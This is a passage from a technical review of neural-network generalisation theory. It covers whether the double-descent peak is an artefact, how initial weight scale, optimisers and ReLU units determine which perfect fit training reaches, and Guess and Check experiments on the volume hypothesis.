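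Spigler and colleagues report that in their follow-up work, the average of several networks performed best near the jamming threshold, where single networks overfit most.

### Is the peak an artefact?

Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in decision trees, which sort inputs into groups, called leaves, and predict one value for each. They first gave a single tree more leaves until it fitted the data. It could not usefully grow further, so they then added parameters by averaging more trees. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object that this experiment changed two things in succession, and they varied the two separately. Adding trees always reduced the error or left it level, and adding leaves gave an ordinary U-shaped or falling curve. The peak appeared exactly at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved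 it. The same was true of boosting, which builds a sequence of trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.

Curth and colleagues make a subtler version of the argument for linear regression. With p features and n examples, the minimum-norm solution above the threshold gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, which are the directions along which the training inputs vary. Each new feature adds a dimension to fit until p = n. After that, the number of fitted dimensions stays at n, and new features only improve the combinations. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or create several by fitting fewer than n combinations and adding surplus features earlier.

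The objection is convincing for trees, where the second descent only reflects the benefit of averaging. It is weaker for linear regression, where the method is the minimum-norm solution on both sides of the threshold and the change at p = n follows from it. Curth and colleagues have explained why the peak occurs and shown that a parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, but an engineer who adds features while using this method will still see the peak.

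Their case covers only non-neural models. Somepalli and colleagues, and Cheng and Spiegel, varied only the network's width. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports an experiment that kept a physical network at a fixed size and varied the number of training examples. The test loss peaked at 6.4 parameters per example. The paper attributes the peak to a spike in the variation of the outputs, and its unexpected position to the network's small size and to limits on its parameters, which cannot be negative. Turning off one training setting removed the peak, so the training procedure mattered here too.

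Curth and colleagues also propose an effective number of parameters, based on how a model combines the training targets to predict at new inputs. Their double descent curves become U-shaped when plotted against this number. Allerbo and Schön (2026) reply that in linear regression this measure has a maximum at p = n, because it is defined similarly to the test error. If so, the U shape partly results from how the axis is defined. Cheng and Spiegel's 2026 experiments with random forests, however, again increased first the number of leaves and then the number of trees, so that part of their evidence is still open to the original objection.

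Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, call double descent an edge case in practice, though still useful for testing general theories of deep learning. They point out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggest that ordinary regularisation may be the reason. Another possible reason is that the models are far from the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting a million images in a thousand classes might take about a billion parameters, more than many image classifiers of the time had.

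The conditions that produce a large peak are unusual. Cheng and Spiegel used many wrong labels, no weight decay and no data augmentation. An engineer who cares only about average test error can probably ignore the peak. But Somepalli and colleagues found that agreement between runs fell somewhat near the threshold even with clean labels and augmented images. Their networks trained for 4,000 passes over the data, though, which is far more than most networks receive.

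## How the recipe selects among perfect fits

Well beyond the interpolation threshold, many functions fit the training data perfectly, and the one a run reaches depends on the recipe. In over-parameterised linear regression, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. Changing the loss, the model's parameterisation or the update rule changes which fit it reaches. Researchers can calculate the new fit exactly for a few simple models, but most of the evidence for ordinary neural networks comes from experiments.

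### Linear classification

A linear classifier adds up its weighted inputs and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The training data are separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Cross-entropy has no minimum on separable data, so the weights grow without bound during training. Their direction can still converge, and the predicted classes depend only on that direction.

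Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, as Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. This classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The limit is the same from any starting point.

This happens because examples far from the boundary soon stop contributing to the weight updates. If y is the label (±1) and f the output, an example's contribution is roughly proportional to e^(−yf), so an example with yf = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with yf = 20. As the weights grow, these differences widen until only the examples nearest the boundary matter. As in linear regression, the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the training inputs never changes, but its effect on the direction of the weight vector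 shrinks to zero as the other part grows.

In theory the starting weights do not matter here, but they can in a training run of ordinary length. Their influence shrinks very slowly because the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if the only training input is (1, 2) with label +1, the maximum-margin direction is also (1, 2). Weights that start at zero point in that direction from the first step. With a learning rate of 1, weights that start at (3, 0) are about (5.5, 5.0) after a million steps. For the new input (1, −1), the maximum-margin classifier predicts the negative class, but the run from (3, 0) predicts the positive class until about step 13 million.

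### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network computes the same weighted sum as linear regression, but it builds each weight from two parameters:

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

Any number can be written as a difference of two squares, so the model can express exactly the same functions as before, and only the path of training changes.

Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to uᵢ is 2uᵢgᵢ, and the slope with respect to vᵢ is −2vᵢgᵢ. With very small steps, training therefore multiplies uᵢ by some factor and divides vᵢ by the same factor, so the product uᵢvᵢ never changes. If every parameter starts at α, then

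wᵢ = α²(e^(sᵢ) − e^(−sᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(sᵢ),

where sᵢ is −4 times the total of gᵢ over training time. For the earlier problem w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the training input is (1, 2), so s₂ is always twice s₁. Writing q for s₁ gives

w₁ = 2α² sinh(q) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2q),

and training raises q until the equation holds.

If α is large, a small q is enough. For small values sinh is nearly linear, so w₂ is about twice w₁ and the run ends near (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. If α is small, q has to be large. Then sinh(2q) is far larger than sinh(q), so nearly all of the output comes from w₂ and the run ends near (0, 2.5).

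| Starting value α | Final weights | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 1.000 |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.422) | 0.155 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |

The solution (0, 2.5) is sparse, meaning that some of its weights are zero. It has the smallest sum of absolute values of any perfect fit, 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2). The solution (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares, 5 compared with 6.25. For values of α in between, the run minimises a mixture of the two. The formula for wᵢ implies that the final weights have the smallest value, among all perfect fits, of

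Σ [ wᵢ · arsinh(wᵢ/2α²) − √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) ].

Up to a constant, this is proportional to the sum of squares when α is very large and approaches a multiple of the sum of absolute values as α shrinks to zero. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, credit this account of the initialisation to Woodworth and colleagues (2020), among others.

Unlike in linear regression, the scale of the starting values therefore affects what kind of solution the recipe reaches. Their relative sizes matter too. If u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂, and all four are large, the run ends at (2.5, 1.25), the same fit that linear regression reached when w₁ had a step size four times that of w₂. As all the starting values shrink towards zero in fixed proportion, the run approaches the sparse solution whatever their relative sizes.

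A small change in the rule for choosing among perfect fits can decide whether the chosen fit predicts well. Kur and colleagues study noise-free regression with far more features than examples, where only a few of the true weights are non-zero. With 1,000 examples and a million features, their formula allows roughly 70 non-zero weights. They use norms that blend the sum of the weights' absolute values with the largest absolute value, and a number κ sets the blend. Minimising the norm along with the training error gives zero training error whether κ is below or above 1. It recovers the true weights for any κ below 1, but for any κ above 1 it spreads the weight over all the features and is as far from the truth as setting every weight to zero. This theorem holds for specially chosen norms in the limit of very large problems, so it does not describe gradient descent directly. In their experiments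 with diagonal networks, though, the late improvement in test error was larger when the initial weights favoured sparse solutions and when the true weights were sparser.

### The optimiser's geometry

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given length, and that direction depends on how one measures length. With the usual Euclidean length, weights that start at zero and are trained to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 move in the direction (1, 2) and end at (1, 2). If length is the largest change in any one weight, the best step changes both weights equally, and the run ends at (1.67, 1.67). If length is the total absolute change, the best step changes only the weight with the larger gradient, and the run ends at (0, 2.5).

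Each of these three endpoints is the shortest perfect fit by its own measure of length. The step rule matches the norm exactly here because there is only one training example. With several, the gradient's direction changes during training, and under squared error the endpoint can also depend on the path. In 2018 Gunasekar and colleagues extended the results on linear models to general classes of optimisers that use only gradients.

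Adaptive optimisers such as AdaGrad and Adam divide each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its past size. In the example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice that for w₁, but this division cancels the difference, so both weights move by equal amounts. AdaGrad started from zero therefore ends at (1.67, 1.67) instead of (1, 2).

*Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart, 2020) proved that the same thing happens in very wide neural networks, which train almost like linear regression on a fixed set of features. Under plain gradient descent, the final function is a minimum-norm fit plus a term left over from the initial weights. In a ReLU network with L layers whose biases start at zero, this term grows with the L-th power of the initial scale. Doubling the scale in a three-layer network makes the term eight times as large, and a small initial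 scale nearly removes it.

An adaptive optimiser changes the minimum-norm part, so a smaller initial scale does not undo its effect. Nonnenmacher and colleagues point out that, with a suitable fixed rescaling matrix, training can reach any perfect fit that the features allow. Training on small batches also shifts the endpoint of an adaptive method, but leaves that of plain gradient descent almost unchanged. In Nonnenmacher and colleagues' experiments on telling handwritten zeros from ones, all the networks reached the same very low training error, yet test performance depended considerably on the optimiser and the initial scale.

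These proofs cover networks whose weights barely change during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that such theorems may explain why training converges without explaining how a network learns its features.

### ReLU units

With ReLU units, the initial weights also determine which examples each unit learns from, because a unit receives no gradient from an example on which it outputs zero. Lai and colleagues analyse a single ReLU unit without a bias. Wherever its training stops, the unit either fits each example exactly or outputs zero on it. Once the set of active examples (those on which the unit's output is above zero) stops changing, training is the same as linear regression on that set alone. It ends at the weights that fit the set and are nearest to the weights the unit had when the set stopped changing.

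Two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have target 1. They are perpendicular, so learning one does not affect the unit's output on the other.

| Start | Final weights | Examples fitted |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (1, 1) | both |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (1, −0.1) | only (1, 0) |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 1) | only (0, 1) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | neither |

Only the first run reaches a perfect fit. In simulations on high-dimensional random data, Lai and colleagues likewise found that a positively labelled example that started inactive stayed inactive, which left the unit at a poor local minimum.

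Adding a second unit lets the network fit every example from other starts, but the learned function still depends on the start. Suppose the network adds the outputs of two ReLU units. If they start at (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), each unit learns one example, and they end at (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1). If both start at (0.1, 0.1), both units learn from both examples and end at (0.5, 0.5). Both networks fit the data perfectly, but at the new input (1, −1) the first outputs 1.1 and the second outputs 0. Unlike in linear regression, shrinking the starting weights does not remove this dependence. With starting weights of size 0.001 and the same signs, the two outputs would be 1.001 and 0, because the difference comes from the signs of the starting weights.

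Lai and colleagues prove a more orderly result for a single unit whose small starting weights make it active on every example. They assume random inputs with far more dimensions than there are examples, which makes the inputs nearly perpendicular. With high probability, the unit then fits all the examples with positive labels and outputs zero on the rest. With one positive and one negative unit, each fits the labels that match its sign. Their extension to more units requires different units to be active on different examples at the start.

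Even then, training usually does not end at the minimum-norm solution. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and the labels have magnitudes near 1, with m negative and k positive. For a single unit in d dimensions, the distance between the trained weights and the minimum-norm weights is of order √(m/d). Lai and colleagues describe the two as very close, since this distance shrinks as d grows. But the minimum-norm weights have length of order √(k/d), which shrinks at the same rate, so the gap does not disappear in high dimensions relative to the size of the weights.

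### One image classifier at 25 starting scales

The solved models suggest that the scale of the initial weights should affect what a network learns. Das, Beneventano and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network with 6.58 million parameters, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used every combination of 25 initial scales (from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard choice), five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, which gave 6,250 trained networks.

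The five optimisers were plain SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) and Muon, which evens out the singular values of each layer's update. Each ran for 300 passes over the data, without augmentation, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell. Das and colleagues kept the version of each network that had the lowest loss on separate validation images. For each recipe, they averaged test accuracy over the ten seeds at each scale and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. They call this difference initialisation memory.

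Plain SGD with batches of 128 fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images at every scale. But its average test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 67.5 at the standard scale and 58.6 at the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points. The spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Momentum hardly helped at this batch size. With batches of 16, the spread was 22.8 points for plain SGD, 10.9 with momentum and 1.6 for Adam.

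The weights followed the same pattern. Under plain SGD, networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights, whereas under Adam, AdamW and Muon, weights that started at different scales moved towards a common size.

With batches of 16, Adam's accuracy varied little, staying between about 83 and 84 per cent at the five scales for which Das and colleagues list results, but it was lower than the 88.1 per cent that plain SGD reached from the smallest scale. Part of that gap comes from the stopping rule, since Adam's validation loss was lowest after only about six passes, and its accuracy kept rising afterwards.

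People also don't normally train such networks using plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, so Das and colleagues tested a standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmented images. At batch size 128, it reached 94.2 per cent from both the smallest and the largest scale, so the spread was zero. They compared only those two scales, and the recipe differs from plain SGD in several ways at once. Augmentation alone reduced the spread of low-learning-rate SGD from 26.5 to 18.9 points.

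With SGD at batch size 128, the spread was 24.2 points for ResNet-56 and 20.4 points for ResNet-110, but these networks no longer fitted the training data at large initial scales. For these deeper networks, the initial scale affects whether training reaches a perfect fit as well as which fit it reaches.

### Why longer training did not remove the effect

The spread hardly changed when Das and colleagues extended the low-learning-rate runs from 300 to 5,000 passes, with one seed per setting. This suggests that a lack of training time doesn't explain it. They argue that the outcome depends on the accumulated strength of whatever pushes training away from the path it would follow with infinitely small steps.

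They illustrate this with a network that has one input and two weights, f(x) = abx. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. A gradient step with learning rate η changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. When one squares the new values and subtracts them, the terms proportional to η cancel, and

new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − η²g²).

With infinitely small steps, a² − b² would keep its initial value. Each real step reduces it by an amount proportional to η². Once the model fits all the data perfectly, g is zero and the reduction stops. Before that point, small batches make g noisy, and the average square of the noise is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. The total effect of batch noise on a² − b² therefore grows with the number of steps times η²/B.

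Weight decay of strength λ acts faster, because it multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηλ at every step. An adaptive optimiser gives a and b different step sizes, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel. Das and colleagues accordingly propose three timescales:

- For SGD without weight decay, the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size.
- For weight decay, λ times the sum of η over all steps.
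- For adaptive optimisers, the sum of η over all steps.

The table applies the first of these to their results for plain SGD, ignoring the gradual decrease in the learning rate. The spreads come from at least five initial scales, and several rows use only one seed.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes over the data | SGD timescale | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
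| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls almost steadily as the timescale grows, and it drops most sharply when the timescale rises above 1. The number of passes predicts the spread much less well. The last row is weaker evidence than the rest, because those networks fitted only 91 per cent of the training images on average.

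Weight decay shows a similar pattern. Two recipes at batch size 128 had the same weight-decay timescale, 0.94, one with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 and the other with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. Their spreads were 17.4 and 18.5 points. Raising λ to 0.005 in the first recipe raised the timescale to 4.7 and reduced the spread to 0.9 points.

Every converged run of the two-weight model has the same product ab and so computes the same function, whatever the value of a² − b². The model therefore explains less about learned functions than about weights. In diagonal networks, the product uᵢvᵢ keeps its initial value under small steps and does affect the learned function. Weight decay shrinks that product, which has the same effect as starting from a smaller α. Because the smallest possible value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² for a given wᵢ is |wᵢ|, penalising the squares of u and v also in effect penalises the sum of absolute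 weights. Weight decay in this model thus replaces the influence of the starting point with a preference for sparse solutions.

Das and colleagues present the timescales as a way to organise their results, since they have no proof for a network like ResNet-9. Batch normalisation, which the ResNets in the main experiments use, probably also contributes to these results. It rescales each unit's values to a standard size across the batch, so multiplying the weights that feed a unit by 25 leaves the function essentially unchanged but makes their gradient 25 times smaller. An SGD step is then 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Part of the spread under SGD may therefore come from the initial scale changing the effective learning rate. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so they would shrink only 25-fold relative to the weights.

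Initialisation memory also measures only differences in average accuracy. When the spread is zero, networks from small and large initial weights are equally accurate on average, but two runs may still learn different functions, since equally accurate networks can fail on different images. A recipe's accuracy can also vary little between scales but more between seeds. At batch size 128 and the smallest scale, the standard deviation of test accuracy across seeds was 2.3 points for Adam and 0.3 for SGD, although much of Adam's variation came from the choice of stopping point.

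### Equal error from different functions

Finding out whether optimisers lead to different functions requires comparing predictions directly, as Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) did in *Same Error, Different Function*. Their networks used the previous 100 days of data to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would vary the next day. The team combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination, and trained each one 13 times. Share prices are too noisy for these networks to fit their training data perfectly, but many different functions predict about equally well.

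Test errors were close, and only seven of the 66 pairs of combinations had a statistically significant difference in average error. To compare the functions, Cortesi and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square difference between two networks' predictions on 564,795 test observations.

To check whether the differences between optimisers came only from different starting weights, Cortesi and colleagues also trained networks from shared initial weights, with the data in the same order. They compared each pair of optimisers in each architecture, making twelve comparisons. In eleven, the two optimisers' predictions were between 1.3 and 7.8 times as far apart as those of repeated runs with either optimiser alone. In the twelfth, Adam against Muon in the transformer, the two distances were about equal.

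The differences were modest but could still affect decisions. Predictions from the matched runs differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the two networks' errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent of that error. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort shares into portfolios by expected volatility. Portfolios based on two fully connected networks earned almost the same return for the risk taken, but one required replacing 16.3 per cent of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5 per cent. That comparison includes years on which the networks had trained.

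In this study, "optimiser" covers the learning rate and weight decay as well as the update rule, because each combination had its own values for both. Changing the learning rate alone also had an effect. When Cortesi and colleagues cut it tenfold late in the training of a fully connected network with SGD, the largest curvature of the loss rose from about 29 to 85 and the training loss kept falling. If the network had already settled at a minimum, the curvature would have stayed the same. The larger steps had been keeping training out of more sharply curved regions, where they would overshoot.

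### Where norms fail to predict the answer

In linear regression and diagonal networks, the selected fit minimises an explicit quantity. Researchers have looked for a similar quantity in general nonlinear networks, often a norm of the weights or of the function, but no known norm predicts which function training will select. Proofs show that the simple candidates fail for some models.

Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that no exact rule of this kind holds even for a single ReLU unit trained with squared error. According to Lai and colleagues, the counterexample has three data points with three features each. An approximate rule does hold. If training reaches a perfect fit, that fit is at most twice as far from the starting point as the nearest perfect fit. An exact rule holds for a unit whose output always rises with its input, such as a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of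 replacing them with zero. The difficulty comes from the flat part of the ReLU, where examples stop contributing to training.

Razin and Cohen gave an example in 2020 where training moves away from every solution with a small norm. The task is to complete a 2-by-2 table. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry is unknown. Any value t there fits the data, and t = 0 gives the smallest sum of squares. The model represents the table as a product of two 2-by-2 matrices, and gradient descent with very small steps adjusts both.

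The determinant of a completed table is t × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. If the two matrices start balanced, which is the matrix version of a² = b², the determinant of their product cannot change sign during training. If it starts positive, the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the other two throughout training. As the training loss falls towards zero, the product of the other two approaches 1 while the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so the top-left entry has to grow without limit. Every norm of the table then goes to infinity, although perfect fits with small norms exist. If the determinant starts negative, the top-left entry need not grow, so the sign of the starting determinant matters however small the initial weights are.

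Razin and Cohen suggested that rank describes this behaviour better than any norm. As the top-left entry grows, the table gets ever closer, relative to its size, to a rank-one table whose second row is a multiple of its first. This fits the example but does not give a general rule for networks with activation functions.

Even a rule that correctly predicted which function training selects would not explain why that function predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues contrast the norm-based explanations with classical learning theory, which has a theorem that if the class of functions a method can return is limited enough, then with enough data, low training error probably means low test error. Large networks can return too many functions for this theorem to be useful, and a low norm is a property of the selected function rather than of the class.

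## Does gradient descent or the architecture do the selecting?

A large network could fit its training data with functions that predict badly on new data, yet trained networks usually predict well. One explanation is the implicit bias of the training procedure. Another is that only a small fraction of the weight settings that fit the data produce bad functions, so almost any method of finding a fit would usually find a good one. Researchers test the second explanation by replacing gradient descent with a method that isn't biased towards any particular perfect fit.

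### Guess and Check

Guess and Check draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it does not. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, define it through a prior distribution P over weight settings and a threshold ε on the training loss L. The accepted network has the same distribution as a single draw from

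P(w | L(w) < ε),

the prior restricted to the settings that fit. The volume of a set of weight settings is its probability under this restricted distribution. The volume hypothesis is the claim that the settings that generalise well have a much greater volume than those that do not.

The threshold is necessary for squared error because the zero-loss set has fewer dimensions than the weight space, so a random draw lands in it with probability zero. Classifiers don't need a threshold if fitting only means labelling every training example correctly.

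The volume hypothesis describes the weight space, not gradient descent. It explains why trained networks generalise only if we also assume that training reaches functions roughly in proportion to their volume. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue that volume alone can't be the basic explanation, because whether a network generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions.

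### Three ways to count

A classifier with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the positive class when the output is above zero. Its only training example is (1, 0), with a positive label, so it fits that example whenever w₁ is positive. At the test inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) it outputs w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂. These add up to 2w₁, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive, and the classifier can label the two test inputs in only three of the four possible ways.

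| Labels at (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Share of functions | Share of volume | Training stops at first fit | Training never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, − | 33.3% | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| +, + | 33.3% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| −, + | 33.3% | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |

The volume column uses a standard normal prior for both weights. Every direction of the weight vector is then equally likely, and half of the directions with w₁ > 0 also have w₁ > |w₂|, which makes both test labels positive.

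Gradient descent initialised from the same distribution changes only w₁, because the second entry of the training input is zero. If training stops as soon as the network fits the training data, the weights never change in the half of runs that start with positive w₁. With small steps, the other half stop with w₁ barely above zero, so w₂ determines the predicted test labels, one of which is negative. If training continues under cross-entropy, w₁ grows without limit and eventually exceeds |w₂| in every run.

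A function's share of the count, its share of the volume and the probability that training produces it are therefore three different quantities, and the last also depends on the stopping rule. The share of the volume that gets both labels right depends on the correct labels. It is a half if both are + and a quarter if they are + and −.

### Does training follow volume?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared volume with training results in realistic networks. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times to classify the same 10,000 handwritten digits as odd or even. They stopped each run after the first pass that left no training errors, then identified the learned function by its labels on 100 test images.

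There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images with two classes. More than half of them contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only 10⁻²³ per cent contain three or fewer. Yet a few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the training runs, and the average error was 1.88 per cent. The same few labellings took up most of the volume. For the most common labellings, the volume and the frequency among training runs typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with convolutional networks, on film reviews and with several other optimisers.

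This is strong evidence that the architecture rules out nearly all conceivable functions. It is weaker evidence about what selects among the few that remain, since a factor of ten is small compared with 10³⁰ but large when choosing between two plausible functions. Mingard and colleagues estimated the volumes from a Gaussian process instead of measuring them by sampling weights. This formula describes random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

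In *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues named the volume hypothesis and ran Guess and Check itself. They drew each weight of LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, uniformly between −1 and 1. Each task had two classes of images and between 2 and 32 training examples. The network could label every training image correctly while getting 10,000 test images wrong, but the randomly drawn networks that fit the training data did much better than that. After rescaling the weights to a standard size, the researchers compared networks with similar training loss and found that Guess and Check performed about as well as SGD.

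Chiang and colleagues compare only networks with equal loss, which removes part of what training contributes. They point out that SGD would do much better without this condition, because most random fits have a higher loss than the networks SGD finds.

### The case against, with 32 examples or fewer

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in how the earlier experiments had initialised SGD. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8 per cent. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

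Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stops with the decision boundary still close to some of those images. The scale of the weights does not affect Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change the predicted classes.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check that already fitted every training image. Further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. This is direct evidence that gradient descent moves towards functions that generalise better within the set of perfect fits, and that these functions are not typical of the set.

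Widening the networks improved SGD but had little effect on Guess and Check or on the probability that a random draw would fit the training data. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse and SGD either worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for small training sets.

The random fits still scored 82.8 per cent on a task where guessing gives about 50, so the architecture contributes a good deal by itself. These results come from at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed rises so fast with each added example. A random labelling matches 32 two-class labels once in about 4.3 billion tries, and 600 ten-class labels once in 10⁶⁰⁰.

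### What can be proved about width and depth

Alexander and colleagues avoid the computation that guessing requires by proving results about matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown table of numbers from a limited set of weighted sums of its entries. The model represents the table as a product of several weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them. Their experiments used a five-by-five table and gave the model 15 sums, which left ten dimensions of the table undetermined. The true table had rank one, so all its rows were multiples of a single row.

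They prove that Guess and Check gets worse as the weight matrices get wider, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. This holds for a linear, tanh or other antisymmetric activation. A product of very wide random matrices behaves like a table of independent normal variables. The 15 known sums of such a table carry no information about the other ten dimensions, so a random table that matches the sums is still random in those dimensions. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the table in some of these cases, with a linear activation and two matrices, so there it is provably better than Guess and Check.

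Depth has the opposite effect. For a linear activation and a suitably normalised prior, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad fit shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of matrices. The theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, and a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so a deep model tends to produce tables like the true one. The theorem therefore shows the benefit of a prior that suits the problem, rather than a benefit of depth for every problem. This may be why it disagrees with Peleg and Hein's experiments, in which depth did harm.

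*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem about ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, but the model has a larger width W and depth D. If we draw the model's weights uniformly, within fixed bounds, from the settings that fit the n training examples, the fraction of new inputs it gets wrong is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

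The bound is small for large n because many settings of a large network's weights reproduce a small network's function. The extra units don't disrupt that function as long as the weights leading from them into the small network are close to zero. This restricts roughly wWD weights and leaves most of the large network's weights, which number about W²D, free, so the small network's function occupies a large volume of weight space. Doubling W doubles the number of examples the bound requires, although it quadruples the number of weights. For a fixed dataset, however, the bound becomes useless as W grows, so it does not contradict Alexander and colleagues' result about width.

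### From 30 training examples to 600

Pakman and colleagues measured volumes for larger training sets by restricting every weight to 1 or −1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. They estimated how many of these have each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, a number they call g(A, Q).

The estimates come from the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. It starts with the same estimate of g for every combination and then walks through the networks:

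1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the accuracies of the new network.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.

Frequent visits raise the estimate, so the walk gradually spends less time on common combinations and more on rare ones. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the procedure replaces f with its square root. The procedure ends when f is within about 0.00001 of 1. The longest of these runs took 645 hours.

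The table compares the test accuracy of gradient descent on the whole training set with the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly, which is what random sampling would typically produce. The two tasks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), each have ten classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
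|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap narrows as the training set grows, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture's role increases with the amount of data. The trend has exceptions, such as a model with an extra convolutional layer, whose gap on MNIST widened from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Part of the narrowing on MNIST comes from both methods approaching 100 per cent accuracy. The ratio of the random fits' error rate to gradient descent's rose, and with 600 images a typical random fit made more than twice as many mistakes as gradient descent.

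The remaining gap of 13.5 points means that gradient descent still reaches networks that are rare among the perfect fits. The number of these networks falls rapidly on both sides of the most common accuracy, and more steeply with more training data, so Guess and Check would almost never produce a network with 88.5 per cent accuracy. The size of the gap also depends on the training settings. With 600 images and small batches, gradient descent scored only 81.7 per cent, which reduces the gap to 6.7 points.

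There is theoretical support for the claim that training reaches rare solutions when weights have only two values. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that the binary perceptron, a single unit with weights of 1 or −1, has some solutions in very dense clusters, and that practical algorithms find these clusters although they make up a small minority of all solutions.

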